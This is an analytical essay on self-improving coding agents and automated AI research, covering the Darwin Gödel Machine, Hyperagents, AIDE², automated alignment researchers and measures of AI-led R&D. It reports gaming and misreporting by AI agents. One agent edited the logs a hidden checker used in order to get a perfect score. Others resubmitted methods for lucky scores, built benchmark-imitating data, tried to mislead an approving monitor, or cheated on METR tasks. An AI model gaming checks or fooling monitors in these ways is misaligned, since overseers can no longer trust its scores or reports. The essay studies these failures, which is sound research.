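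One run used SWE-bench Verified, and another used Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the selection, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7% and the original 14.2%. The original agent scored about the same on both sets of Polyglot tasks, so the best agent's seven-point drop probably comes from selection, since the top scorer among dozens of agents has usually benefited from luck as well as ability.

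Most of the gain remained, though, and some of it carried over to Polyglot, a test not used in the selection, where the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the tasks. The useful changes included a tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts and had a language model choose among them.

### A perfect score without the intended behaviour

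In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agents' language model, which sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that every test had passed when it had run nothing. They set the system to evolve agents that avoided this, and a program searched each agent's logs for signs of invented tool use. The highest possible score was 2. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, without solving the problem. Against its instructions, it had altered the records that the checking program relied on, so the program found nothing wrong.

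The agents could not see the checking code, and the researchers observed such behaviour more often when the code was visible to the agents. The case proves that the failure can occur even when the check is hidden. It does not show how often this happens, because Zhang and colleagues describe one agent and give no count for the others. It also does not show why the agent reorganised its logs. The agent may have done so to raise its score, or it may have had some other reason and raised the score by accident. Selection on the score would favour its descendants in both cases.

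### Editing the procedure for improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a parent's logs into a proposal and designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts. The table gives test scores for the starting agent, the best agent from each run (median of five runs), and a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had designed for or adapted to the task.

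| Task | Starting agent | Best hyperagent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (full Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71% | 59% |
| Writing reward functions for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

The differences between the two systems on the last two tasks could be due to chance. The starting agent scored 0% at predicting acceptance only because it failed to answer in the required format, so the gain on that task looks larger than it is. During one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, which suggests that guessing would score about 50%.

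Zhang and colleagues then moved the rewriting part to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, it typically produced an agent that scored 62%, compared with 0% for the original rewriting part. When the rewriting part could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could again be due to chance. Experience clearly sped up early progress, but it may not have raised the final score.

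Some hyperagents also wrote tools to track their own progress. One tool subtracted the average score over earlier rounds from the average over recent rounds, much like the robot dog's calculation in *The Playground Experiment*. Another detected the agent that accepted almost every paper, and a correction raised accuracy from 49% to 63%. These tools used scores that came from outside the hyperagents, since the conferences' decisions were already known.

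The scoring stayed fixed in every experiment. When hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, their average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the researchers' own rule. These differences were not significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. They warn that withholding the final test tasks from agents prevents leaks but does not stop an agent from gaming the scores that guide its training.

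### Hidden tests in AIDE²

The company Weco uses a hidden test to select changes to its research agent, AIDE. AIDE writes many versions of a machine-learning program, runs them and refines the promising ones, according to the directory AI Engineer. In AIDE², which Weco announced in July 2026, an outer loop rewrites AIDE. The loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps those that score better, according to an overview in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

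Suppose a new version of the agent exploits a flaw in the visible test to raise its visible score from 60 to 80, but its hidden score stays at 55. The outer loop discards that version. If another version gains five points on both tests, the loop keeps it. Under this rule, cheating on the visible test doesn't help a version get kept. The newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) relays Weco's report that the inner agent cheated less as the run went on.

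A hidden test loses some of its value each time an outer loop uses it to choose which version to keep. If the loop compares 100 equally good versions, and chance moves each score by about two points, the winner will score about five points above its true level. Only a further test not used in the selection can reveal this. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) mentions gains on held-out benchmarks but notes that Weco had not yet released code, data or material for independent replication. Without these, outsiders cannot check the gains or how Weco counted cheating.

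### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives much more detail about its system, in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other language models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of behaviour, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions and complying with disguised harmful requests.

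Five agents work on one behaviour at a time. Each reads a shared literature survey, proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result. After a monitoring model approves the code, the agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and all five agents see the result. The agents know the benchmarks' names but never see the test questions. They continue for up to 48 hours.

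For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The program then takes the geometric mean across benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. If a method achieves 80%, 80% and 5% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. The program also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

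The agents did not know that a further benchmark existed. For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest visible score also beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen ones with Petri, an automated audit that draws a model into conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. By contrast, when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

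The agents' methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven behaviours for which the 28 human researchers had submitted any. But each person's idea was tried once, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' score upwards and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version's alignment score on Petri rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the agent had optimised the Petri score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment.

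### What the 39 cases of cheating show

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs, each producing one method, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approved its plans. Some runs fall into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its behaviour, and it repeated a method that already worked and scored higher by chance.

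Repeating a measurement is normally good practice, but here the ranking kept the highest score instead of the average. If chance typically moves each score by two points, the best of five repeats will be about 2.3 points too high on average. The ranking therefore gave agents a reason to repeat runs, although no experiment tested whether a different ranking would have stopped them.

The monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of runs, but the true share may differ. A monitor first scanned the records, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones in full. The same model had done the research, so it may have overlooked the same things when reviewing. If the monitoring missed half the cases, the true share would be nearly 5%. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder could leave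 fewer traces.

The observations above concern problems for which people had already built benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research also includes vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. Both the agents and the people checking such work could miss systematic errors in it, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result.

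### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two questions that had no benchmark. They took the questions from research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the agents' work as conference submissions. One question was about the personas language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a prediction model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing.

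The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

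The agents had good reason to expect rejection. They could send drafts to a separate agent that saw only the paper and a review form, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It made many of the objections the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims but did not rethink the data or methods. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

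This does not show that the reviewing agent could recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything, like the judge in the theory section, would also have rejected them.

The agents were also poor at deciding how long to continue. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their money for model use unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to spend it.

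Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a stronger conclusion. Instead, the agents usually replaced attractive claims with negative results. Some of the collaborators thought settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking.

Claude Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded in one study and failed in the other. The comparison is not controlled, because a top conference is a higher standard than an untrained model. Still, the agents' behaviour suggests why the results differed. In Chen and colleagues' system, an agent could find out within hours that an idea had failed, and the next attempt started from a reliable score. The agents working on open questions had to judge for themselves whether an experiment was conclusive, and they often decided too early.

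Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an agent had done the work, had answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-written the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original model or software is unlikely to fully explain them.

### Measures from inside the laboratories

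AI companies can observe far more research than outside researchers can. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from within companies. Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and voluntary.

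In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. It put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

If the ratings are accurate, the index shows that Claude leads a growing share of the work, but not how much faster the research goes, since an agent can lead a project slowly or badly. The two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study led their projects from the first experiment to the finished paper, and both failed.

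The ratings themselves could be wrong in a way that grows over time. Suppose the raters recognise all the work that Claude leads but also credit Claude with leading a fraction f of the rest. If they report 26%, the true share is

(0.26 − f) / (1 − f),

which is about 18% if f is 10%. A constant error of that size cannot explain the rise, because the February figure would then have been at least 10%. But f may have increased. As Claude does more under human direction, more projects fall close to the line between helping and leading, and a model that favours its own work might count them as led. People could test this by rating a random sample of projects from both months without seeing the models' ratings.

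Human assessments can have problems too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that cited a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the number of respondents, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

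### When cheating changes the measurement

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating can matter so much.

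| Length of task | Honest successes | Successes through cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 70% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 15% |
| 16 hours | 40% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 25% |

The success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 10 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, and at 32 hours if they count as successes. Cheating never accounts for more than a quarter of the runs, but the estimate triples because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The range of estimates can therefore be wide even when most runs involve no cheating.

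Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not existed. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR could narrow the range between the two resulting estimates by closing the shortcuts and running the same tasks again.

The upper estimate, 270 hours, would be an extrapolation even if the model had never cheated, because it is far beyond what METR's tasks could measure. According to Anthropic, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that this was near the tasks' limit.
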